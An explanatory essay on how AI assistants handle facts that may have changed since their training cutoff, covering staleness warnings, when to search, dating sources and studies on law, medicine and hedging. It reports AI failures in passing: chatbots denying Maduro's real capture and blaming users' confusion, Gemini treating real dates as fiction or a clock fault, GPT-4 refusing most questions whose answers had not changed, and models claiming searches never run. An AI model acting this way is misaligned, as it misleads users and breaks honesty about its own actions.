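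It mistook some changeable questions for settled ones, such as how to contact a Russian bank from abroad or how to use a state family benefit to build a house. The answers depend on company policy and law, though the questions look like requests for instructions. It made the opposite mistake about twice as often, including on the area of Liechtenstein and who won recognition as best actor in 2024. A few of these mistakes are debatable. For example, the linguists labelled the number of living elephant species as evergreen, but the International Union for Conservation of Nature began listing African elephants as two species in 2021.

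Labelling questions also misses facts that the assistant adds in its answer. "Who is Messi?" is one of the linguists' examples of an evergreen question, and he will always be an Argentine footballer. But a typical answer also names his current club, which can change. A rater has to look at the claims in the answer as well as the question.

### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide

Anthropic's instruction to suggest a search when Claude is not certain partly relies on models being less sure of facts that have changed. But Pletenev and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's uncertainty and whether a question's answer can change, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. GPT-4o's decisions to search the web followed the evergreen label, which marks questions whose answers don't change, much more closely than any measure of uncertainty.

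Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested whether various measures of confidence could separate facts that had changed since a model's cutoff from facts that had not. They asked six models with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024 about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. The measures scored between 0.49 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, models gave 31 percent of their stale answers with more confidence than the median correct one. That makes sense, because a model that learned "Alder is the minister" from two years of consistent reports has a firm memory of it, even if Alder has since been replaced.

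The researchers did find a signal in the models' internal activations. A simple classifier trained on those activations, using examples of facts that had and hadn't changed, scored 0.83 to 0.95. It probably picks up how changeable each fact appears in the training data, since the models never saw any news of the changes themselves. That would make it another way of estimating r. Raters can't see activations, so they have to judge from the subject matter.

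### Questions that do not mention the present

Many questions that need a warning, like the one about blood lead levels, have no word that marks them as time-sensitive. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) created 312 questions on German law for *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one, a tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email, and the landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. That was the law until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough.

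A model trained before the change would answer in the landlord's favor. If a given paragraph of a statute changes once in 20 years, the chance of a change within 18 months is only about 7 percent. Under the stakes test, the answer still needs a warning because the tenant could lose their home by relying on the old rule. The researchers identified amendments that matter by looking for changes in rights, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, amounts or jurisdiction. Raters could check answers for the same features.

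Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, drew 16,501 medical questions from systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies, and found that the answers to 512 of them (about 3 percent) had changed over time. All eight models they tested had memorised some outdated answers. Whether a warning is needed can depend on which answer the assistant gives. Later research is unlikely to reverse a statement that two drugs interact dangerously, but one new study could make a statement that there is no known interaction false, and the user would have no reason to suspect it.

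Software commands change faster than legal thresholds, but an outdated command often does less harm. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries by Wang and colleagues, which found that 25 to 38 percent of the relevant calls in model-written code were deprecated (the library's maintainers advise against them and may remove them). A command that no longer exists usually produces an error message, so the user finds out within seconds. An outdated legal threshold gives no such signal, and a command that still runs but has become insecure often gives none either.

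Giving the model a document doesn't remove the problem, because the document may be old too. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. The best overall accuracy was 68.5 percent, but it was 26.7 percent on questions that came with a version of a rule that didn't apply. Even when the document is current, the model may not fully use it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models updated guidelines. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8 percent of its responses but fully incorporated it in 58.5 percent.

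### Warnings on settled facts

The opposite error is to warn about facts that haven't changed and probably won't. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their time-dependent questions in 2023, it declined to answer 95 percent of those whose answers had changed since 2018, but also 79 percent of those whose answers hadn't. Users could therefore learn very little from a refusal about whether a fact was out of date. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and a refusal is worse for the user than a warning, but users also learn little from a warning that appears on nearly every answer.

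Answers about past events rarely need a warning that they may be out of date. The best actor of 2024 and the years of someone's presidency are fixed, so a mistake about them comes from faulty recall.

In some cases the warning could lead the reader to a false answer. Another of Prior and colleagues' questions concerns a police officer who, on 3 March 2017, ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the available judge. A law that took effect on 24 August 2017 allows officers to do this, but too late to make this order lawful. An assistant that applies the old rule is right. If it adds that the law may have changed, a reader who looks up the current text could wrongly conclude that the officer acted lawfully.

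## What should the warning say?

A staleness flag is wording that marks an answer as possibly out of date. Suppose a user who is about to write to the transport minister asks for the minister's name. The assistant could give the name and add "this may be out of date", or it could say "Alder held the post in January 2026. There may have been a reshuffle since, and the ministry's website lists the current minister." The longer flag has four parts: a claim, a date when it was true, the kind of change that may have happened since, and a place to check.

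### The parts of a flag

The warning should give a date on which the fact was true, which can be earlier than the model's stated cutoff. If Birch had replaced Alder on 20 January, "Alder is the minister as of the end of January 2026" would be false, while "as of late 2025" would be true. An assistant can seldom trace a fact to the last report it learned from, so it usually uses a general cutoff date, which may be far off for the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on facts from different periods with what the models claimed to know. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed knowledge of periods up to early 2023. Its developer's stated cutoff is December 2023, so a warning with that date would have been two and a half years too late for those facts. An assistant that is unsure should therefore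 use an earlier, less exact date.

The warning also has to be attached to the right claim. An answer about Messi needs one for his current club but not for his place of birth. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets an assistant that is uncertain about much of its answer put a qualifier near the relevant part or at the end. But at the end of a long answer, "some of this may have changed" doesn't tell the reader which part. An assistant can also avoid the need for a warning by leaving out the claim, and OpenAI wants assistants to omit uncertain details that aren't essential.

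Users can check a fact more quickly if the warning names the likely change. If the German tenant whose landlord rejected an emailed objection is warned that "the rules on how you must submit an objection may have changed", the tenant knows what to look up. A general remark that laws change doesn't help with that.

The warning should direct the reader to a source they can find without relying on the model's memory, such as a ministry's website or the current text of a statute. Links the model recalls from memory are risky. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user says Gemini offered to add links as references on a website. All the links the user checked led to error pages.

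Few answers need all four parts at length. A date and a pointer are usually enough for a minister's name, but the tenant needs the full version.

### One question, three wordings

Suppose again that the model's cutoff is 31 January 2026, that Birch replaced Alder as transport minister on 10 April, and that a user asks on 1 May who the minister is.

| Answer | What it asserts | True on 1 May? | What the reader can do with it |
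|---|---|---|---|
| "Alder is the minister." | Alder holds the post now | No | Use it, with no sign that it needs checking |
| "Alder is the minister, as of January 2026." | Alder held the post in January | Yes | See that it is three months old and look for changes since |
| "Alder is the minister, but I may be out of date." | Alder probably holds the post now, and the model's knowledge may be old | Only the second part | Check, without knowing how far back to look |

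The warning "I may be out of date" is true of every model after its cutoff. It doesn't help a reader decide which facts to check, because it would be equally true beside a minister's name, a share price or the boiling point of water.

The dated claim stays true because it is only about the date it gives. If someone replaces Alder as minister in April, "Alder is the minister" becomes false, but "As of January 2026, Alder is the minister" remains true. A dated claim can still be wrong. "As of January 2026, Cole is the minister" will always be false, and a rater can confirm that from the historical record.

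But the user asked about May. A user who is told "Alder, as of January" will normally infer that the speaker has no reason to think Alder has left. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference an implicature, in which the listener assumes that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned anything important. The inference is reasonable here, since the model has no information about April. It fails when the model could work out that a change was due. If a user asks in December 2029 who the US president is, "as of June 2028, Donald Trump is president" is true but misleading. A better answer would be that Trump's term has ended and that the model's information doesn't cover who won the election.

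OpenAI's Model Spec contains a dated answer of this type. A user asks who is on the Giants' roster, and the example answer begins "As of August 2023" and lists players for the San Francisco baseball team. OpenAI marks this answer as compliant when the assistant has a stored memory that the user supports San Francisco. When the assistant has no such context, OpenAI marks a nearly identical answer with the same date as a violation, because "the giants" could also be a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. Both examples are about guessing which team the user means, and OpenAI does not comment on the date in either.

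The example shows how to word a dated claim, but it doesn't show that a date is enough. Baseball teams change their rosters many times in a season, so a list from August 2023 was almost certainly wrong about the current team by October 2025, when OpenAI published this version of the Spec. In an honest warning, the assistant would have told the user this and pointed them to the team's website.

The Spec also gives a compliant and a non-compliant answer about Paraguay's population. The compliant one, written after a web search, gives the figure "as of January 8, 2025". That is the date of the search, whereas "as of August 2023" appears to be the end of the model's knowledge. Readers can't tell which is meant from "as of" alone, so the assistant should make clear when it is answering from memory ("my information runs to January 2026"). The non-compliant answer puts the population "currently"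 at 6,109,644, "according to the 2022 national census". Although it gives the census year, "currently" turns an old count into a claim about today. The assistant could have written "The 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people", which would have stayed true.

Wikipedia's editors can mark a statement that may go out of date with an "as of" template. It prints the date in the sentence and puts the article in a maintenance category for that month, so that other editors can find statements that need updating. Nobody comes back to update a chat answer, so the reader has to look for newer information. The warning therefore needs to include a place to check as well as a date.

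### How readers respond to expressed doubt

The closest experiments tested general expressions of doubt, not warnings that an answer may be out of date. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and the third saw no hedges. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they appeared on both right and wrong answers.

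| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

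First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people overruled the AI's wrong answers less than half the time and did worse on those questions than people with no AI.

The first person is also better for outdated facts because it makes clear that the model is the one lacking information. "It's unclear who the minister is" is false, since everyone in the country can find out. Participants seem to have read the wordings this way. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7 percent attributed the doubt to limits of the system, compared with 7.4 percent of those who saw impersonal ones.

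The hedges also had drawbacks. When the AI was right, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 94.8 percent of the time if it didn't hedge and 83.1 percent if it did. People who saw first-person hedges on half the answers were also less willing to use the system. Hedges that appear mainly on answers likely to be wrong should cause less of both problems than hedges assigned at random.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16 percent after a phrase that mentioned "some uncertainty" before a guess, 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase,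 so the order is more reliable than the exact values. If there is a 4 percent chance that an office has changed hands since the cutoff, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Alder" would lead nearly everyone to discard an answer that is probably right. A dated claim lets the assistant say firmly who held the office in January without claiming to know who holds it in May.

It would be a mistake to strengthen the warning with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm 95 percent sure that Alder was minister in January". *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had people answer questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63.0 to 69.0 percent and their confidence from 66.7 to 77.7 percent. When the answer came with the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62.4 to 69.9 percent, but people's confidence rose more, from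 68.5 to 84.5 percent. Adding the model's confidence mostly made people surer of themselves. OpenAI's default is to avoid percentages and use ordinary phrases, including "If my information is up to date".

Where the doubt appears in an answer also affects how people respond to it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words highlighted in red. A comparison group saw no scores. Highlighted words increased agreement with the model, while scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. No version reliably improved accuracy.

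This result is a warning against marking every changeable word in an answer, because readers may treat unmarked words as checked. But the three displays differed in design (a bar, a diagram and coloured text) as well as in detail, and none gave a reason for the doubt or a place to check. The result doesn't show that a sentence such as "his club may have changed since January" would discourage checking.

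### General disclaimers

Most chatbots display a permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more specific information in an experiment with 500 people. A baseline group of 116 saw only the line, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The others first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk of AI with an example from a health conversation. Some cards covered AI in general and others its use for health, and some groups also read why the risks arise. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

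Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among those who saw cards. Cards specific to health reduced trust more than general ones. Explaining the mechanism had no clear further effect (p = 0.071), which is some reason to leave an explanation of training data out of a staleness flag. The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 among those who saw cards, a difference that could be chance. This supports including a place to check in the flag, since a reader can use it without having to judge the model.

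The comparison favours the cards, because people had to spend at least five seconds on each one and rate its importance, and people don't read staleness flags that carefully. Every group also got the general line, so the experiment can't show whether the line has any effect.

Readers plausibly learn to skip a warning they see on every answer, but these experiments each took place in a single session and none tested this. The nearest evidence is Kim and colleagues' finding on willingness to use the system, which concerns annoyance or distrust more than inattention. A test would need to show people the same warning for weeks and then measure how often they check an answer that is out of date.

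### When the user already has the news

Sometimes the user knows more than the model. A user might write on 1 May that Birch has replaced Alder and ask for help with a letter to Birch. Under Anthropic's rule of neither confirming nor denying such claims, Claude can say that its information ends in January and that it can't confirm the change. It can then write the letter, because helping with the user's task doesn't require vouching for the claim.

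Other assistants have denied true events outright. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and a few hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The assistants from Anthropic and Google did not make this mistake.

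Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture, and wrote that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The date qualifies only the claim about Maduro's office, so CJR is too generous when it calls the answer technically accurate on that basis. The answer also said, without a date, that there had been no invasion resulting in his capture, which was false, and suggested that reports of one came from misinformation. Dating a claim doesn't prevent this error if the assistant then uses the claim as evidence against something that happened later. CJR blames the failure on the assistants not searching, since ChatGPT searched and answered the same question correctly two days later.

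A stale answer leaves the user with old information, but an assistant that denies a recent fact can also convince the user that correct information is wrong. Karpathy knew what year it was when Gemini 3 accused him of trickery, but someone asking about a rumoured coup or a product recall may not be sure what is true.

A denial can also appear only in the model's reasoning, where a rater who sees just the final answer could miss it. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The summary of its reasoning shows that it treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model's reasoning attributed correct 2025 dates to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised and then placed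 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

A model that admits ignorance when asked about recent events may still pass judgment on what a user tells it about them. When Pęzik and colleagues asked models about events after their knowledge cutoffs, Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 percent of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent. Yet the forum user's complaint is about the same Gemini 2.5 family.

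### The risk of accepting false news

An assistant that believed every user would have the opposite fault. Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, or flattering agreement, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its position only to agree. Maduro's capture, for example, was real, but Dirga (2026) reported in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* that many viral images of the arrest were AI-generated. An assistant that correctly accepted the news could still have been wrong to accept a photograph of it.

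A model's memory is a poor guide to which claims are false. When *RealFactBench* (2025) tested models on fact-checking, GPT-4o was 70.07 percent accurate on material from before 2024 but only 48.74 percent accurate on the newest material.

An assistant that denies whatever seems improbable will deny some of the year's most important news, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If ministers change every four years on average, the chance of a change between 31 January and 1 May is about 6 percent. Suppose users are 50 times as likely to report a new minister when there is one as when there isn't. The odds that a report is true are then 50 × 0.06/0.94, or about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76 percent. For an event with an initial chance of 1 in 10,000, such as one country seizing another's president, the same users' reports would have only a 0.5 percent probability of being true. A true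 report and a hoax would both get this low figure.

Neither confirming nor denying avoids both errors, but it sounds unhelpful when the user can see the event in the news. This matters little if the assistant goes on to help. The rule needs two limits, which Anthropic's wording partly leaves to judgment. First, it covers only events after the cutoff, so if the user says that Birch replaced Alder in 2024, the assistant can answer that Alder took office that year and was still in office in January 2026. Second, how far the assistant should act on an unconfirmed claim depends on the stakes. Addressing a letter to Birch does little harm if the user is wrong. But if a user reports that regulators doubled the maximum dose of a medicine last month and asks how much to take, the assistant should keep to the limit it knows, give its date, and refer the user to the current label or a pharmacist.

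## When should the assistant search instead of answering from memory?

Suppose again that the model's cutoff is 31 January 2026, that Birch replaced Alder on 10 April, and that a user asks on 1 May who the transport minister is. "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed" is about the best answer an assistant can give without browsing. It is a poor answer from an assistant that can search the web, because it leaves the user to check something the assistant could have checked on the ministry's website in seconds.

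With a search tool, there are fewer facts a model could not have known. A model that can search has no excuse for missing a change that has been on a ministry's front page for three weeks. It can still be excused for missing a resignation that no website has reported yet or a price that only logged-in customers can see. A model is also excused if the developer has switched search off.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should try to fill gaps in its information from context or trusted outside sources, including web browsing, before it asks the user, and should use tools to improve its confidence "when appropriate". These general instructions have the lowest level of authority, so a user can override them by asking for a quick guess from memory. Anthropic's published prompts require a search only in particular cases. Prompts that users have extracted from Claude reportedly include an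 instruction to search first for any present-day fact, but Anthropic has not published that text, so a rater can't treat it as an official rule.

### Deciding to search

A search takes longer than reading a warning, but it can remove the error rather than only flag it. Suppose a search delays the answer by ten seconds. With ministers changing every four years on average, the chance that Alder has left since January is about 6 percent. If the user is writing a formal letter and a wrong name would waste half an hour, the expected loss is nearly two minutes, so the search is worth the wait. In a casual quiz where a mistake wastes ten seconds, the expected loss is under a second, and the assistant can answer from memory. When a mistake would waste a day's work, a ten-second search saves time on average if the chance of change is above about 1 in 3,000. These estimates assume the search finds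 the right answer, which it often doesn't.

An assistant searches too little if it answers from memory when the fact has changed, and too much if it looks up the boiling point of water. A test has to measure both errors, because an assistant that searches on every question would get a perfect score if the test measured only the first.

To decide whether to search, an assistant has to notice that the answer could have changed. Pletenev and colleagues found that GPT-4o's searches depend more on the type of question than on the model's uncertainty. But the questions about blood lead levels and the German tenant's emailed objection look like requests for settled rules, so an assistant may not notice that it should search.

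ChatGPT clearly searched too little when it denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. A plausible explanation is that the event seemed so unlikely that the model tried to correct the question instead of looking up the news. If so, the assistant is least likely to search when events are surprising, which is also when its memory is least reliable.

Developers can let a separate component decide when to search, such as Pletenev and colleagues' classifier or Zhang and Choi's system with its 50 percent threshold. Any single threshold will cause too many searches for trivia and too few for medicine and law, so the component also needs to estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

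When the assistant does search, outdated memory can lead it to write a bad query. A model that assumes it is still 2024 may search for "transport minister 2024" and find articles that confirm its old answer. Searching for "Alder transport minister" causes a similar problem, because it favours pages that mention Alder. Searching for "current transport minister", with the country and today's date, avoids both problems. For a legal dispute, the query also needs the date of the events, because the law in force at that time usually applies.

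### Reading the date on a page

A web page can have several dates, including the day someone wrote it, the day someone last edited it and the day its facts were true. The assistant needs the last of these, which is often missing. A December 2025 copy of MercoPress' *Paraguay's population below 2015 projections, census shows* (2023) has "December 4th 2025" at the top, apparently the date of the visit, and the article's own date of 1 September 2023 further down. An assistant that took the first date it found would present a two-year-old figure as new.

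An undated page can't be older than the latest event it mentions. A list of ministers that includes Birch must be from 10 April or later. A list that includes Alder could be from any time since 2024, and even a page written this week could contain an old list. The assistant should then look for a second, dated source or tell the user that the page is undated.

When a search result conflicts with the model's memory, the assistant should compare their dates and use the newer evidence. If it remembers Alder as minister and finds a 2023 article naming Cole, it should still answer Alder, because its memory is newer. If it finds a ministry announcement from 10 April naming Birch, it should answer Birch, because its training text ends in January and can't count against a later announcement.

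Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages and had language models rank them by relevance. The models ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, even though the text was the same. That preference helps with a question about the current minister, but it would also raise the ranking of an old page if the website changed only its date.

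The last step is to tell the user the source's date. If the newest source naming Birch is a news report from 12 April, "Birch, according to a news report of 12 April" is more exact than "Birch, as of 1 May". The assistant should be just as exact when a search finds nothing. If the search was reasonable, it can say "I found no report of a change since January", but it shouldn't say "there has been no change", because an empty search can't establish that.

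### The population of Paraguay

OpenAI's Model Spec uses a question about Paraguay's population to show when an assistant should browse. The answer from memory gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644, and OpenAI marks it as a violation because the knowledge is likely out of date. The compliant answer, from a web search, gives approximately 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data reworked by the website Worldometer.

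The two figures differ by 863,163 people. If both were right for their dates, Paraguay's population would have grown by 14 percent in at most three years, or more than 4 percent a year. It actually grows by less than 1 percent a year, so growth since the census explains only about 100,000 of the difference, and the rest is a disagreement between sources.

The census figure is preliminary and was released by Paraguay's National Institute of Statistics in August 2023. MercoPress reported that projections from 2015 had put the 2022 population much higher, at 7,453,695. City Population, a website that compiles census results, lists a slightly different 2022 total of 6,109,903, which it describes as adjusted for people the census missed. The institute has since raised its 2022 estimate further, to about 6.28 million.

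| Source | Date of figure | Population |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-compliant answer (preliminary census) | 2022 | 6,109,644 |
| National Institute of Statistics, as reported by CEIC | December 2024 | 6.4 million |
| World Bank | 2024 | 6,929,153 |
| OpenAI's compliant answer (Worldometer, from UN data) | January 2025 | 6,972,807 |

The institute's figure in the table comes from *Paraguay Population*, by the data company CEIC, and the World Bank's comes from its Spanish-language country page, Banco Mundial's *Paraguay*. The non-compliant answer is about 290,000 below the institute's 6.4 million, and the compliant answer is about 570,000 above it. The compliant answer nearly matches the World Bank's figure, but this is weak confirmation because the answer is based on UN data and the World Bank relies heavily on UN population data too.

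Paraguayan censuses may be unreliable. CEPAL's *Proyección de la Población por Sexo y Edad, según Departamento, 2000-2025*, a presentation on the website of the UN's economic commission for Latin America, estimates that the 2012 census missed 25.6 percent of the population, counting a little over 4.8 million people out of about 6.4 million. That correction now looks too large, since the institute puts the 2012 population at 5.76 million. The 2015 projections started from the higher number, which helps explain why they overshot the 2022 census by more than a million.

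The institute's present series uses the 2022 census and adjusts for people the census missed, so it is probably the best of these estimates. If so, the answer OpenAI prefers is more recent but less accurate. OpenAI's preference is still reasonable as a judgment of method, because the compliant answer involved a search and gave a source and a date, while the other presented an old count as current. But using 6,972,807 as a reference answer would be a mistake, since a grader would then mark the institute's 6.4 million as wrong.

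In the compliant answer, the assistant also stopped at the first plausible figure. A better answer would be "About 6.4 million, according to Paraguay's statistics institute, though UN-based estimates are closer to 7 million." Unlike "approximately 6,972,807," this rounds uncertain numbers, as the Spec advises.

### Memory, web search and a dated archive

Prior and colleagues measured how much a search helps when the law has changed since the model's cutoff. Of their 312 questions on German statutes, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, which was later than the training data of the two models they tested on them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They compared three sources of information:

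- **Memory:** the model answered with no outside text.
- **Open web search:** the model had its provider's search tool and decided for itself whether to use it.
- **Curated retrieval:** a program took the date of the events from the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date and gave the model the most relevant of the remaining paragraphs.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing those paragraphs. One ranked each paragraph by the numerical similarity of its text to the question, and the other had the model pick from the statute's table of contents. Gemini 3 Flash then graded the answers from 0 to 1 on several criteria. The table gives the percentage of answers with a perfect score for the legal outcome, for the version of the law and for the reasoning.

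| Source of information | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | Version | Reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Version | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40 | 14 | 0 | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Open web search | 47 | 17 | 3 | 63 | 56 | 17 |
| Curated, by similarity | 83 | 75 | 50 | 87 | 70 | 51 |
| Curated, by table of contents | 83 | 73 | 46 | 83 | 71 | 50 |

The outcome column overstates how well the models did. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the tenant's objection was valid, so a model can reach the right conclusion from the wrong law. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40 percent of outcomes right but never got a perfect score for reasoning. A rater who checks only the conclusion would pass many of those answers.

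Claude also knew a little more than its score from memory indicates. The prompt required models to reply with a fixed sentence if the information provided was not sufficient, which Claude did 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Refusing was the more honest response. A reader of ChatGPT's answers would have had no sign that the law had changed.

With web search, Claude applied the right version in 64 of the 115 questions instead of 6, while ChatGPT improved only from 16 to 19. ChatGPT may seldom have searched, or it may have searched and found or used the wrong text. The researchers don't report how often either model searched, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

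Results from a third model, DeepSeek v3.2, suggest that forcing a search wouldn't be enough. The model had no search tool, so the researchers ran a web search for every question and pasted short extracts into its input. On questions about a single provision of older law, the rate at which it chose the right version rose only from 12 to 15 percent. The extracts may not have included the version it needed.

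The test design favours curated retrieval because the researchers wrote their questions from the same database that they used for retrieval, so the right text was always there to find. All the questions also came from just six statutes. Outside such a test, somebody has to build the archive and keep it up to date. The web scores are also less certain than the curated ones, because a legal expert who regraded a sample agreed less with the AI grader on answers from memory and web search. But the gap is too large for grading errors to explain. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting text for the right date, since the two ways of choosing paragraphs did about equally well and accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter from some questions.

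### When the newest page is the wrong one

The other 197 questions concern events from before an amendment, such as the police officer's blood test order of March 2017. For these, a search can replace the correct law, recalled from memory, with the current one. On questions about a single provision, web search lowered ChatGPT-5.2's share of correct outcomes from 50 to 47 percent, although its reasoning improved. It raised the share for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 from 35 to 64 percent.

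Prior and colleagues split these questions at October 2014 and found that answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower on the older ones. They found no significant difference in any other setting, and infer that the preference for recent law comes mainly from web search rather than from the models.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found that models strongly favored the new law even without search. They used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Courts had decided half of the cases under the old statutes because the events predated the code. Nine models had to name the provisions that applied in samples of these cases. All scored above 0.70 out of 1 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Between 69 and 94 percent of each model's errors came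 from applying the new code to a case under the old law.

The two studies are compatible. Every question in Prior and colleagues' split required a superseded version, so they compared older facts with newer ones. Huang and colleagues compared cases under superseded law with cases under current law, which is a better test of whether a model is biased toward the newest rule. Their result suggests that web search adds to a bias that models already have.

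The models could tell old provisions from new ones at least 88 percent of the time and correctly answered more than 80 percent of questions about which law applies when, but they failed to apply that knowledge to a set of facts. A short hint about choosing the law by date raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to a little over 0.1. An assistant that searches for a legal rule should therefore first establish when the events happened, then look for the text in force on that date.

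### When a flagged answer is not good enough

In most cases, an assistant that can't search may still give its old information with a warning. In its 30 October and 9 November 2026 prompts for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic makes an exception for over-the-counter medicines when the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child. The exception doesn't apply to healthcare professionals asking as part of their job.

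Claude must ask for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither. If search is available, Claude looks for the product's label and checks it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, the US government's database of medicine labels. It then reports the dose on the label and any instruction to ask a doctor. If search is off or Claude can't find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

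A dose can go out of date when the product changes. In 2011, American manufacturers began to replace infant paracetamol drops containing 80 milligrams in 0.8 millilitres with a weaker liquid containing 160 milligrams in 5 millilitres, so the same dose required a different number of millilitres. Faulty recall is at least as dangerous, since the model may confuse two products or two weight ranges. The rule protects against both problems without anyone having to work out which has happened.

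A warning is too weak here because it only works if the reader acts on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, people who saw first-person hedges still overruled the AI's wrong answers less than half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a remembered dose has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and a parent has a 50 percent chance of using it despite the warning. There is then a 1 percent chance that the parent uses a wrong dose, and a 49 percent chance that the parent uses the right one and saves the minute it takes to read the label. With these figures, the flagged number is worth giving only if a wrong dose is less than 49 times as bad as losing that minute, and an overdose is far worse than that.

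Even when the stakes are high, the assistant can answer from memory and flag the answer as uncertain if the user can't reach a reliable source in time. A parent asking about a medicine dose usually has the bottle in hand, so withholding the number does little harm. But if someone needs first aid and no help is nearby, an answer that is probably right could be worth much more than a referral.

OpenAI reaches a similar result in two of the Spec's examples. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of an unusual word (a 32-character string computed from the word). Answering "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash violates the Spec, while recommending a tool that computes the hash complies. In the other, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, and answering "It looks like ibuprofen" is also a violation. In both cases, hedging doesn't excuse a guess that the user could easily replace with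 a reliable answer, though neither case is about outdated facts.

Anthropic's rule is narrow because it applies only when the user mentions a child. For adults, the general paragraph on outdated information still allows Claude to give a dose from memory with a warning. A parent who asks how much ibuprofen to give someone who weighs 12 kilograms hasn't explicitly mentioned a child, though a person of that weight is almost certainly a toddler. A rater who followed the wording strictly would let Claude answer from memory.

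### Searches that never happened

A model can write "I checked the ministry's website, and Alder is the current minister" without having searched. This is worse than giving the outdated answer alone, because it removes the reader's reason to check and makes information from January look as if it was confirmed today. The Model Spec's rule against lying requires the assistant to be open about its actions as well as its knowledge, so falsely claiming to have checked breaks the rule even if Alder is still in office.

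A rater usually can't tell from the answer alone whether the assistant searched. A link is some evidence of a search, but models can also produce links from memory, and the page behind a real link may not support the answer. The full transcript is much better evidence. OpenAI describes a search as a message from the assistant to a tool, followed by a message containing the tool's reply. If the assistant claims to have searched and the transcript has no such messages, the claim is probably false.

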